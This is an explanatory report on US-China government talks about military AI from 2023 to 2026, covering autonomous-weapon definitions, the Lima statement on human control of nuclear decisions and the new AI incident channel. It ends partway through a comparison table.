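# US-China talks on narrow AI issues such as autonomous weapons

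## What a working group on military AI would be

The United States and China hold government talks on artificial intelligence (AI), but they have no known joint working group on autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets on their own once activated. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a standing AI Dialogue and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. There are also proposals for narrower military talks. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese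 author each suggest steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

### Working groups and other forums

In diplomacy, a working group is a committee of officials from each side with a fixed subject. Leaders or ministers give it a mandate, each government names an agency to lead its side, and the officials meet on a schedule and report back. The product can be as modest as a shared text or a procedure for who calls whom.

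US-China economic talks offer a clear model for a working group on military AI. The South China Morning Post's *China and US set up finance and economic discussion channels* reports that the two countries created one working group on the economy and another on finance in September 2023, after Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had met in Beijing. Deputy-level officials would meet regularly, with extra sessions as needed, and both groups would report to Yellen and He. The US Treasury described the groups' job as discussing policy and exchanging information about the two economies, which did not oblige them to reach an agreement.

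The US and Chinese militaries already have such a group for encounters at sea and in the air, and it meets twice a year. 24 Chasa's *САЩ и Китай проведоха преговори за морска сигурност в Хавай*, a Bulgarian version of a Reuters report, describes its November 2025 session in Hawaii. Officers reviewed typical encounters between their ships and aircraft so that front-line crews would handle future ones more safely. In the statement announcing the talks, the Chinese navy also criticised US freedom-of-navigation operations, the voyages and flights by which the United States contests Chinese claims to the surrounding waters. The officers could therefore work on safe conduct while their governments still disagreed about whether the American ships should be there at all. This is probably the format's most useful feature for a subject like weapons, where the rivalry will continue.

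The choice of lead agency strongly affects what a group can discuss. When the two governments met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts led by a White House and a State Department official, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. The present AI Dialogue has a different limitation. He Lifeng and Bessent chaired its September session, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China's commerce ministry placed that session under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither man runs an armed force, and a group on weapons would need people who do, or at least people who answer to them.

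Press coverage uses "working group" loosely. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported analysts' view that the September summit mattered because it had established working groups. The summit did produce a group by that name, but it deals with barriers to farm trade, according to the White House fact sheet cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On the military side, Xinhua listed a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two countries' armed forces, but no group on weapons.

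A summit statement is quicker to produce than anything a working group does, but less detailed. Two leaders agree on a sentence, and each government then publishes a readout, its own summary of the meeting. In Lima in November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the starting point for Saltini and Pan (2024) in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. The November 2026 understanding on military decisions is even less detailed. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Officials in a working group could decide which operations are "major" and what "involved" means, which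 two presidents almost certainly will not do at a summit.

Treaty negotiations require far more of both sides. Delegations with authority to commit their governments bargain over binding text, which the US Senate must then approve. Trump has said he wants talks on that scale, though about arms control in general. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints the White House fact sheet, says that he advocated three-way arms control negotiations with Russia and China in September. China's list of outcomes from the same summit doesn't mention such negotiations. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Brookings fellow Kyle Chan told AFP that he considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

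There are also unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track 2 (talks between governments are Track 1). The participants are scholars, former officials and retired officers, who cannot commit a government to anything. The best-documented series on military AI brings together the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 rounds since October 2019. The experts also wrote two glossaries, one American and one Chinese, because they could not be sure they meant the same things by the same words.

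Members of the Tsinghua centre differ on how far official military talks should go at this stage. Sun Chenghao, a fellow there, argues in that collection that on military questions the two governments should deepen the principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". His reasons are that nuclear and other strategic forces are too sensitive for much openness, that checking compliance is hard and that trust is low. He would leave some of the harder questions of definition to Track 2 for now. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, would go somewhat further and wants the two countries to explore confidence-building measures on military AI. Sun's caution applies much more to a group that would discuss real weapons and their software than to one that would spend its first year on vocabulary.

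### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The working group would need some time to agree on vocabulary. The American glossary, Brookings (2024), uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Chinese government's official definition is much narrower. The American definition works well enough for classifying real systems.

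A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person makes the choice to attack. A pilot at a ground station watches the video feed, chooses the target and releases the missile, though the aircraft may hold its altitude and follow a route by itself. Calling an aircraft a drone does not show whether it is autonomous, since the glossary uses the word for any vehicle under remote or automatic control.

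The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships can defend against missiles automatically. A missile flying low over the sea may leave the crew only seconds to react, so they can put the system into automatic mode. Its radar then finds the incoming object, its computer calculates from speed and course whether the object is a threat, and the gun fires. Although a sailor can stop it, the definition still covers the system because it selects and engages targets without further input. The glossary's term for this is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Navies have had such guns for decades, and few people object to them.

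The third system is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Some models send back video and wait for an operator to approve the strike, so a person makes the decision, as with the piloted drone. Others pick their own target. Israel's Harpy searches for radar signals and dives on the source. A person chooses the area and the moment of launch but never sees the particular radar that the weapon destroys. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons is about machines that pick their own targets, especially if they hunt people or vehicles instead of radars. The two versions can also differ only in their software, so they may look identical from the outside.

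Autonomous weapons don't require AI in the modern sense. A Phalanx, for example, follows fixed rules about speed and direction. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Rajan, 2025) therefore treats weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions as a subset of autonomous weapons, with their own dangers, such as poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings.

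Conversely, much military AI is not part of any weapon. Software can sift satellite images and intercepted messages and give an officer a list of suggested targets. If the officer approves one and a crewed aircraft bombs it, no autonomous weapon was involved, even though software did most of the choosing. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes how research on military AI began with autonomous weapons, while AI has since spread into the decisions around targeting, across many locations and connected systems. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

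The group's name therefore matters. A group on "autonomous weapons" would leave out targeting software, arguably the more pressing problem. Naming it "military AI" instead would include that software, along with intelligence analysis, command systems and even routine office work, all of which Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists among the military uses of AI.

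### Limiting a use and governing a technology

A rule that a human must make the decision to fire limits one use of AI but not the technology itself. An army that accepts the rule may still buy the most capable models on the market and use them for everything else. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the understanding that Bessent described in November are both limits of this kind. Bessent stressed that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries over AI.

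Governing AI as a technology means setting rules for how companies build, test and release powerful models, regardless of who uses them. The rules would mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. The same model might write software for a bank and summarise intelligence for an army, so restricting it affects both industry and defence, as well as which country leads in AI. Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up its work to China, according to CBS News.

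In practice, officials mix governing a technology with limiting its use. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A working group on testing, which governs the technology, would need model evaluators from companies and government institutes, while one on human command, which limits its use, would need officers and military lawyers.

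Limits on use put the side that accepts them at some disadvantage, whatever Bessent said about competition. Liao told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Requiring a human to understand and approve each decision slows that down, and how much depends on what the rule demands. The Brookings glossary sets a fairly high standard for "meaningful human control". Operators must make informed and conscious decisions, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether an attack is lawful. The weapon must also be tested, and the operators trained, well enough for them to control it effectively. An officer who taps "approve" every ten seconds is involved in the decision but would not meet that standard.

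### Confidence-building and arms control

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with some way for each side to verify that the other is complying. Confidence-building measures are more modest. Lonergan describes them as voluntary, non-binding steps that increase transparency and help rivals communicate, in the hope of lowering the risk of unintended conflict. Examples include hotlines and advance notice of military exercises. By her reading, the AI Dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, since they have no enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of AI power.

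The case for such measures is that one government might misread an AI incident as an attack by the other. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a scenario from a group of American and Chinese experts whose work helps inform official discussions. In it, an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation, and the affected government has minutes to decide whether the other side has attacked it. A telephone call might help if the caller is believable, and it wouldn't require either side to limit its arsenal.

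Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph silos, but neither can easily establish whether a loitering munition waited for an operator's approval in the past or will wait for it in a war. A working group could still try to write limits. If it began with notification and shared definitions, however, it would have something to deliver before anyone had solved the verification problem.

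### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- 15 November 2023: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in California, agree to hold government talks on AI.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold the first of these talks in Geneva.
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 19 May 2026: China's foreign ministry confirms that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
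- 23 to 25 September 2026: During Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments establish the AI Dialogue and agree to create the incident channel.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, where Xi calls for AI to stay under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported; Bessent describes the understanding on military decisions the next day.

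## The first official talks and the statement on nuclear weapons, 2023 to 2024

### The summit at Woodside

Four days before Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, a Hong Kong newspaper reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, such as drones, and out of the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. The article, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources. Such a pledge would have gone further than anything the two governments are known to have agreed since.

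Specialists doubted the story at once. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) reported no sign that either government would accept a binding restriction, and American law arguably stops a president from making one without Congress. The US ambassador to APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum whose summit had brought the leaders together, did not expect an agreement on AI. Bishop (2023), in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, a newsletter on Chinese politics, "would be shocked" by a pledge. Bishop had instead heard of a possible working group on AI, which the Chinese side also wanted as a place to complain about technology controls.

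The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has a single sentence on AI, in which both presidents back government talks to address the dangers of advanced systems and make AI safer. It doesn't mention autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) likewise mentions only the talks. Matt Sheehan pointed out in a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Huang, Kardon and Sheehan's *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023), that the Chinese government's statement was vaguer and put AI in a list of subjects for cooperation, next to counter-narcotics. The summit created a working group on illegal drugs but not one on AI.

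The nuclear part of the scoop reflected a real American aim. In June 2023 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced that the White House would seek a global accord barring AI from authorising nuclear use without a human in the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. At Woodside, the two governments set up no formal discussions on AI in nuclear command, and Sullivan would just keep talking to Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official, according to a New York Times report quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*.

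The half on conventional weapons had much less basis. Joe Wang, a former official at the State Department and the National Security Council (NSC), told Breaking Defense that American and Chinese interests could align on nuclear weapons, but that with conventional weapons "it gets a little murkier". The newspaper's sources may have mistaken an American wish for an agreed text.

### The meeting in Geneva

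The promised talks took place six months later, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the NSC, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. They brought colleagues from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024).

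China's chair was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. His name appears in the Chinese readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs published with a translation. Officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office came with him. Neither government listed its defence ministry or its armed forces.

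US officials had worked hard to lower expectations for the talks. They told reporters that they wanted an exchange of views and no joint statement, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). They ruled out any technical collaboration or bargaining over "technology protection policies", which mainly meant the controls on selling advanced chips to China.

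Each government then published its own account. According to the American account, US officials discussed the benefits of AI for poorer and richer countries alike and the need for safe, secure and trustworthy systems. They also raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in their Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, that the US spokesperson did not explain what misuse she meant.

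According to the Chinese account, Yang's delegation called for the United Nations to lead AI governance, which Keaten and Chan thought could sideline the United States. It also took what the translation calls a "stern stance" on American restrictions against China's AI sector. The two sides agreed that AI brings both opportunities and risks and recommitted themselves to what their presidents had settled at Woodside, but they produced no other joint result.

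The evidence from 2024 mostly suggests that the Geneva meeting was about AI risk in general, although Brookings described it two years later as a meeting on the military applications of AI. Before the meeting, a senior American official told The Washington Times (2024) that the talks would focus on "risk and safety with an emphasis on advanced systems". The Chinese foreign ministry announced a discussion of technological risks and global governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). When reporters asked whether the two countries would work on keeping AI out of nuclear command, an American official said only that they would discuss "the full range of risks". Neither government's readout of the meeting mentions weapons or armed forces.

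Military uses probably did come up. In June 2024 The Washington Times reported, citing Chhabra, that China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces during the Geneva talks. That is the paper's paraphrase, however, and its direct quotes from him give only the American position, that autonomous systems should be kept away from launch decisions, and his view that every country should agree to it. The article also describes American hopes for a "risk hierarchy" for military AI and an exchange of information on each side's testing. Brookings may therefore have described what Washington hoped to discuss, which was more military than what the two delegations were willing to put on record.

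The mismatch between the delegations, which Brookings blames for the drift into politics and trade, was mostly between their leaders. China did send the ministries that deal with the technology. But Chhabra and Center worked on technology, while Yang worked on relations with the United States and could be expected to treat AI as one item in that relationship.

Sheehan had warned after Woodside that Chinese agencies were competing over AI. The internet regulator had written China's domestic AI rules, and the science ministry had led the delegation to Britain's AI safety summit. Neither agency chaired the Chinese side in Geneva. The American delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls that China wanted to complain about.

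Geopolitechs inferred from the friendly language in both readouts that a second round was likely, though it also expected China to tie AI talks to the dispute over chips. Diplomats use the term linkage for making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025, and neither government seems to have explained why. The most plausible reason is that each side mainly wanted something the other would not offer. China wanted to discuss export controls, which the Americans had excluded in advance, and the Americans wanted a commitment on nuclear weapons that China was not yet ready to give. RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, doubted soon after the meeting that anyone could fully separate talks on AI from the rest of the relationship.

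Sullivan (2026) gives a more favorable account in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He writes that the session produced no significant results but did identify areas of risk that needed further work. He does not name the areas.

### The wording from Lima

Biden and Xi last met as presidents on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same English phrase but says they "stressed" this need.

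The American readout has a second sentence on military matters, about developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which China's first readout lacks. The omission almost certainly didn't reflect a disagreement, because China's foreign ministry spokesperson put out a longer account about three and a half hours later, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which lists both sentences among the "common understandings" of the meeting. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, saw a possible sign of reluctance in the placement of the nuclear line, which is the last sentence of the main body of the Chinese readout. This is weak evidence, since the whole passage on AI came last.

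The nuclear phrase appears in a paragraph about AI but doesn't mention AI itself. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) added the words "instead of AI" to make the meaning plain. Taken literally, the official text excludes any machine from the decision, including one that follows simple fixed rules. The Soviet Union built something close to such a machine during the Cold War. The Washington Times describes its Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", as able to launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead. The system reportedly remains in use.

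### Which part of nuclear command the phrase covers

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers every step from the first sensor to the order that reaches a missile crew, and the decision to use nuclear weapons comes near the end. The table compares the Lima phrase with a broader American commitment from 2022 to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." on nuclear use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense repeated that commitment shortly before Woodside, according to Lawfare. The table's descriptions broadly follow American practice.

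| Step | What happens | Lima, 2024 | US policy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars later track the missile | No | Probably |
| Warning | Duty officers and computers judge whether the signals show a real attack | No | Yes |
| Analysis | Staff work out who fired, how many missiles and at what | No | Yes |
| Options | Military planners present the leader with possible responses | No | Yes |
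| Decision | The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and which | Yes | Yes |
| Transmission | A coded order goes out to crews, who check it and launch | Unclear | Yes |

Neither text bans AI from the earlier steps. The American policy allows software to sort satellite data, for example, as long as a person takes part. The Lima phrase does not require a person at those steps. Suppose an AI system reports forty incoming missiles, identifies the attacker and ranks three responses, and the president has ten minutes and picks the top one. This would be consistent with what both governments affirmed in Lima, even if no person had checked the warning, because a human controlled the decision.

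The warning step has mattered in the past. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. Petrov had no authority to use nuclear weapons, so the Lima phrase does not cover a job like his, and a government could give that job to software without breaching it.

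Researchers worry about these early steps more than about a machine that launches missiles on its own. Anadolu's *81 years after first atomic test, AI increases nuclear risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on software that supports military decisions. Such software can quickly combine data from satellites, sensors and open sources, which may give leaders a better picture of events. But it can also make errors that are hard to see, and officials under pressure tend to accept its output without enough scrutiny, which is known as automation bias. In a crisis, it could also shorten the time people spend checking. At an online meeting in June 2024, many experts from the five long-established nuclear powers also saw the speeding up of leaders' decisions as the major problem with AI in nuclear systems, according to the Geneva Centre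 for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable*.

It is unclear whether the Lima phrase covers transmission of the order, because it does not specify whether people must carry out the decision as well as make it. A system like Perimeter seems to breach the phrase, since no leader decides anything at the moment it fires. Its defenders could answer that the leader who switched it on had already made the decision. A working group could settle both points quickly if the two governments wanted that, but each might well prefer to keep the ambiguity.

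### Why China resisted, and why it accepted

China refused to sign the texts that Washington and its partners wrote, but its resistance had little to do with wanting AI to launch its missiles. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told the South China Morning Post (2024) at the time of the Geneva talks that China's policy community supports keeping humans in the loop and limiting AI in nuclear weapon systems. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, said Chinese officials had spoken clearly against applying AI to nuclear weapons.

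One of those texts was an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which the State Department launched in February 2023. Zhao told Breaking Defense that China often declines to endorse "responsible" practices because it considers the word politically charged and too subjective, and that China wanted to counterbalance American efforts to set military standards for AI. The first version of the declaration had a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it in November 2023 so that it would not become a "stumbling block" for other states. The American official in charge announced the removal two days before Woodside. Washington was therefore asking Beijing for a promise that it had just dropped from its own declaration.

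A further explanation, according to Lawfare, is that the United States had already committed itself to human control in 2022, so it had nothing left to offer in exchange for a Chinese promise. People also tend to value a proposal less when an adversary makes it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Chinese officials might have agreed with the whole proposal and still questioned American motives.

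Sullivan, who ran the negotiation, gives two reasons of his own. The first is that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. The second is that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a bilateral text with Washington would have shown a difference between Beijing and Moscow. The Geneva record of the five powers' experts is consistent with this. It notes that those governments had been unable to agree even on a high-level declaration of human responsibility for nuclear use, and the reasons it lists for their caution include secrecy, competition and a belief that the technology was not mature enough to discuss.

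In September 2024 China again declined to endorse a broader text, a non-binding blueprint that called for human control over "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. About 60 governments endorsed it at a summit on military AI in Seoul, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Two months later, in Lima, Xi affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

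Sullivan would not explain the change. When asked in Lima whether China's position had changed, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). In 2026 he said that the sentence had taken more than a year to negotiate. American and Chinese experts in the unofficial talks led by Brookings and Tsinghua reportedly also helped prepare for the agreement.

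The wording probably explains much of why China agreed in Lima but not in Seoul. The Seoul text would have required China to accept human control over steps such as warning and analysis, where it was investing heavily, while the Lima statement covered only one step, which China had no apparent plan to automate. The Lima statement also came from two presidents on equal terms, so China did not have to join a document associated with Washington. Timing may have helped too. Biden had two months left in office, and the Chinese readout emphasizes a smooth transition to the next administration, so a sign of goodwill that required little of China had some use.

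At first sight, the Lima phrase is harder to reconcile with the earlier breakdown of nuclear arms control talks. American and Chinese officials had held a rare meeting on arms control in November 2023. The Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and reduce the risk of clashes in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that by May 2024 China had given no substantive response and had declined a second meeting. In July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry suspended the talks and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

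Yet four months later Xi accepted a sentence about nuclear weapons, partly because it did not limit China's arsenal. In Lima, Sullivan distinguished arms control, which is about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from risk reduction, which is about avoiding mistakes. China was expanding its arsenal and did not want to discuss numbers. In June, Kurt Campbell, the US Deputy Secretary of State, had said that China was reluctant to have any discussion that implied a limit on its arsenal but might talk about other nuclear questions, including AI, according to The Washington Times.

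The sentence also seems to have gone through a different channel. After Woodside, Sullivan and Wang Yi continued to handle the subject outside the arms control talks, so China could halt those talks to punish Washington over Taiwan without ending this discussion. This gives some support to the case for narrow topics, but the three American proposals from 2023 were also narrow, and modest by arms control standards, and China answered none of them.

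### One agreement or two statements of policy

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the American readout would state the matter "as an agreement", but the readout uses the verb "affirmed". The press mostly followed Sullivan, as in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* for Reuters. The two governments issued separate readouts with a phrase in common, and there is no signed document or joint text.

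Brookings argues that this was not a formal agreement. It says each government had decided for its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and neither made its restraint conditional on the other's. The two governments negotiated "the timing and context of the announcement, not the adherence to the policy". Brookings offers this as a model for later talks on AI, in which each side would do what it already considers sensible and tell the other about it.

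This is right about the form and about the United States, which gave up nothing in Lima, but it fits China less well. Before the Geneva talks, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use and that China's military had not (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). If China had such a policy, it had kept it out of every text that other governments offered. The year of negotiation also suggests that more than the timing of an announcement was at issue. In Lima, then, China made a new public commitment in its president's name, which other governments can quote back to it.

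Whether the label matters depends on what an agreement is expected to do. If China put a machine in charge of launching missiles, the United States would have no legal complaint and probably no way to find out. The same would be true if the two governments had only announced matching policies. The commitment works through reputation and through officers and engineers on each side acting on what their president said. It also did not bind Biden's successor. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it forward.

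### What the two governments have done since

American policy was already stricter than the Lima phrase. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted that a national security memorandum had included an explicit prohibition in October 2024. The framework issued with the memorandum forbids agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. This repeats the 2022 formula and so covers the steps before and after the decision.

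In December 2024, Congress passed the defence authorisation act for 2025, which contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. The statement also mentions validating messages from command authorities, which is part of the transmission step that the Lima phrase does not address. A statement of policy is weaker than a ban. A 2023 bill would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

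China has published nothing comparable about its own forces, as far as is known, but it has invested in the parts of the chain that the Lima phrase leaves out. According to the Arms Control Association, a Chinese government document describes improvements to strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response as an answer to American missile defence and other programmes. The Pentagon claims that China is progressing towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would fire back before the incoming missiles land, but the Chinese document does not confirm this.

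In June 2026, SIPRI estimated that China had about 620 nuclear warheads, up from roughly 500 two years earlier, with at most 34 of them deployed with operational forces, according to The New Indian Express' *First N-strike was the fear. Misreading is the new one*. SIPRI also assessed China's early-warning satellites, which can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch.

These developments bear on the human control that Xi affirmed. China long planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards, which would give its leaders time to find out what had happened. Leaders who intend to fire on warning have only minutes and must depend on sensor data and analysis. A Chinese president could keep full control of the decision, as the statement requires, while having less and less information that doesn't come from machines. The same applies to American and Russian leaders,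 who already keep some of their forces ready to launch on warning.

Some specialists still consider the use of AI in nuclear forces the most promising subject for further agreements. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that cooperation on this subject may have more potential than cooperation on other AI or nuclear issues. The Lima agreement supports that view, though the two governments took more than a year to agree on one phrase about the least controversial step. The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 applies the idea of human control to major military operations in general, where far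 more people make decisions and both armed forces have stronger reasons to automate them. For nuclear weapons, the obvious next subject is the warning step, and the two governments could begin by telling each other whether a person must confirm an alarm before it reaches the president.

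## The 2026 dialogue and the channel for AI incidents

### The Beijing summit and the summer preparations

For the first sixteen months of Trump's second term, the two governments held no official talks devoted to AI. They argued mostly about chips and computing power, and Washington was lukewarm about another round of safety talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. A month later, at the Munich Security Conference, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI.

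Trump went to Beijing in May, and details of the agreement on AI came out piecemeal. On the second day of the visit, neither government had issued a readout, so the Council on Foreign Relations' *Making Sense of the Trump-Xi Summit* had to rely on interviews. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the readouts that followed didn't explicitly mention technology. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed the planned dialogue, which the White House had still not formally announced.

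Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. Trump was less sure, telling Fox News that it was "a little hard" to talk about guardrails while the two countries were competing, but that he wanted some anyway.

Autonomous weapons may have been on the agenda in Beijing. According to The Wire China, American media named three AI subjects for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Neither government confirmed this. Bessent later mentioned versions of the first and third subjects, but not autonomous weapons. One side may have dropped the subject, or it may never have been on the agenda. A media report before the Woodside summit proved wrong, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this one.

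Five unnamed sources told Reuters in July that Bessent would lead the American delegation. China was still deciding which ministries to send and wanted technical engagement instead of political talks, according to Quartz (2026). Beijing seems to have accepted at least some of the criticism of the mismatched delegations in Geneva.

*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters report from early September, gives the fullest account of what Washington wanted. American officials hoped to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. They had floated the idea of asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. They worried that a Chinese company would soon have a model as good at hacking as Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. They also planned to complain about distillation, the practice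 of training a cheaper model on the output of a more expensive one.

Chinese officials repeatedly told their counterparts that the AI talks mattered to them, and they regarded the talks as a major result for the September summit. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial dialogue on AI, carried American proposals to Chinese contacts. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that the Chinese doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. They had some grounds for doubt, because Trump had signed an order in June for cybersecurity reviews of frontier models before release, but the reviews were voluntary and the government had not published the criteria. China's own position was not entirely consistent, since it had just signed an American-backed G20 text that discourages rules made specifically for AI.

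### New York and Washington in September

Bessent and He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices, where American officials proposed a dialogue through which each government could notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent as saying that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. The discussion was part of trade consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, terms that are common in Chinese readouts of meetings.

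Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Trump had written beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On arrival, Xi instead said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control.

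The American account is a White House fact sheet from late on 25 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times quotes its short passage on AI. China's account is spread over several texts. The foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) is the readout of the leaders' talks, and Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) gives Xi's remarks on AI in more detail. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and a later commerce ministry statement give the agreed results.

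| Point | US fact sheet, passage on AI | Chinese texts |
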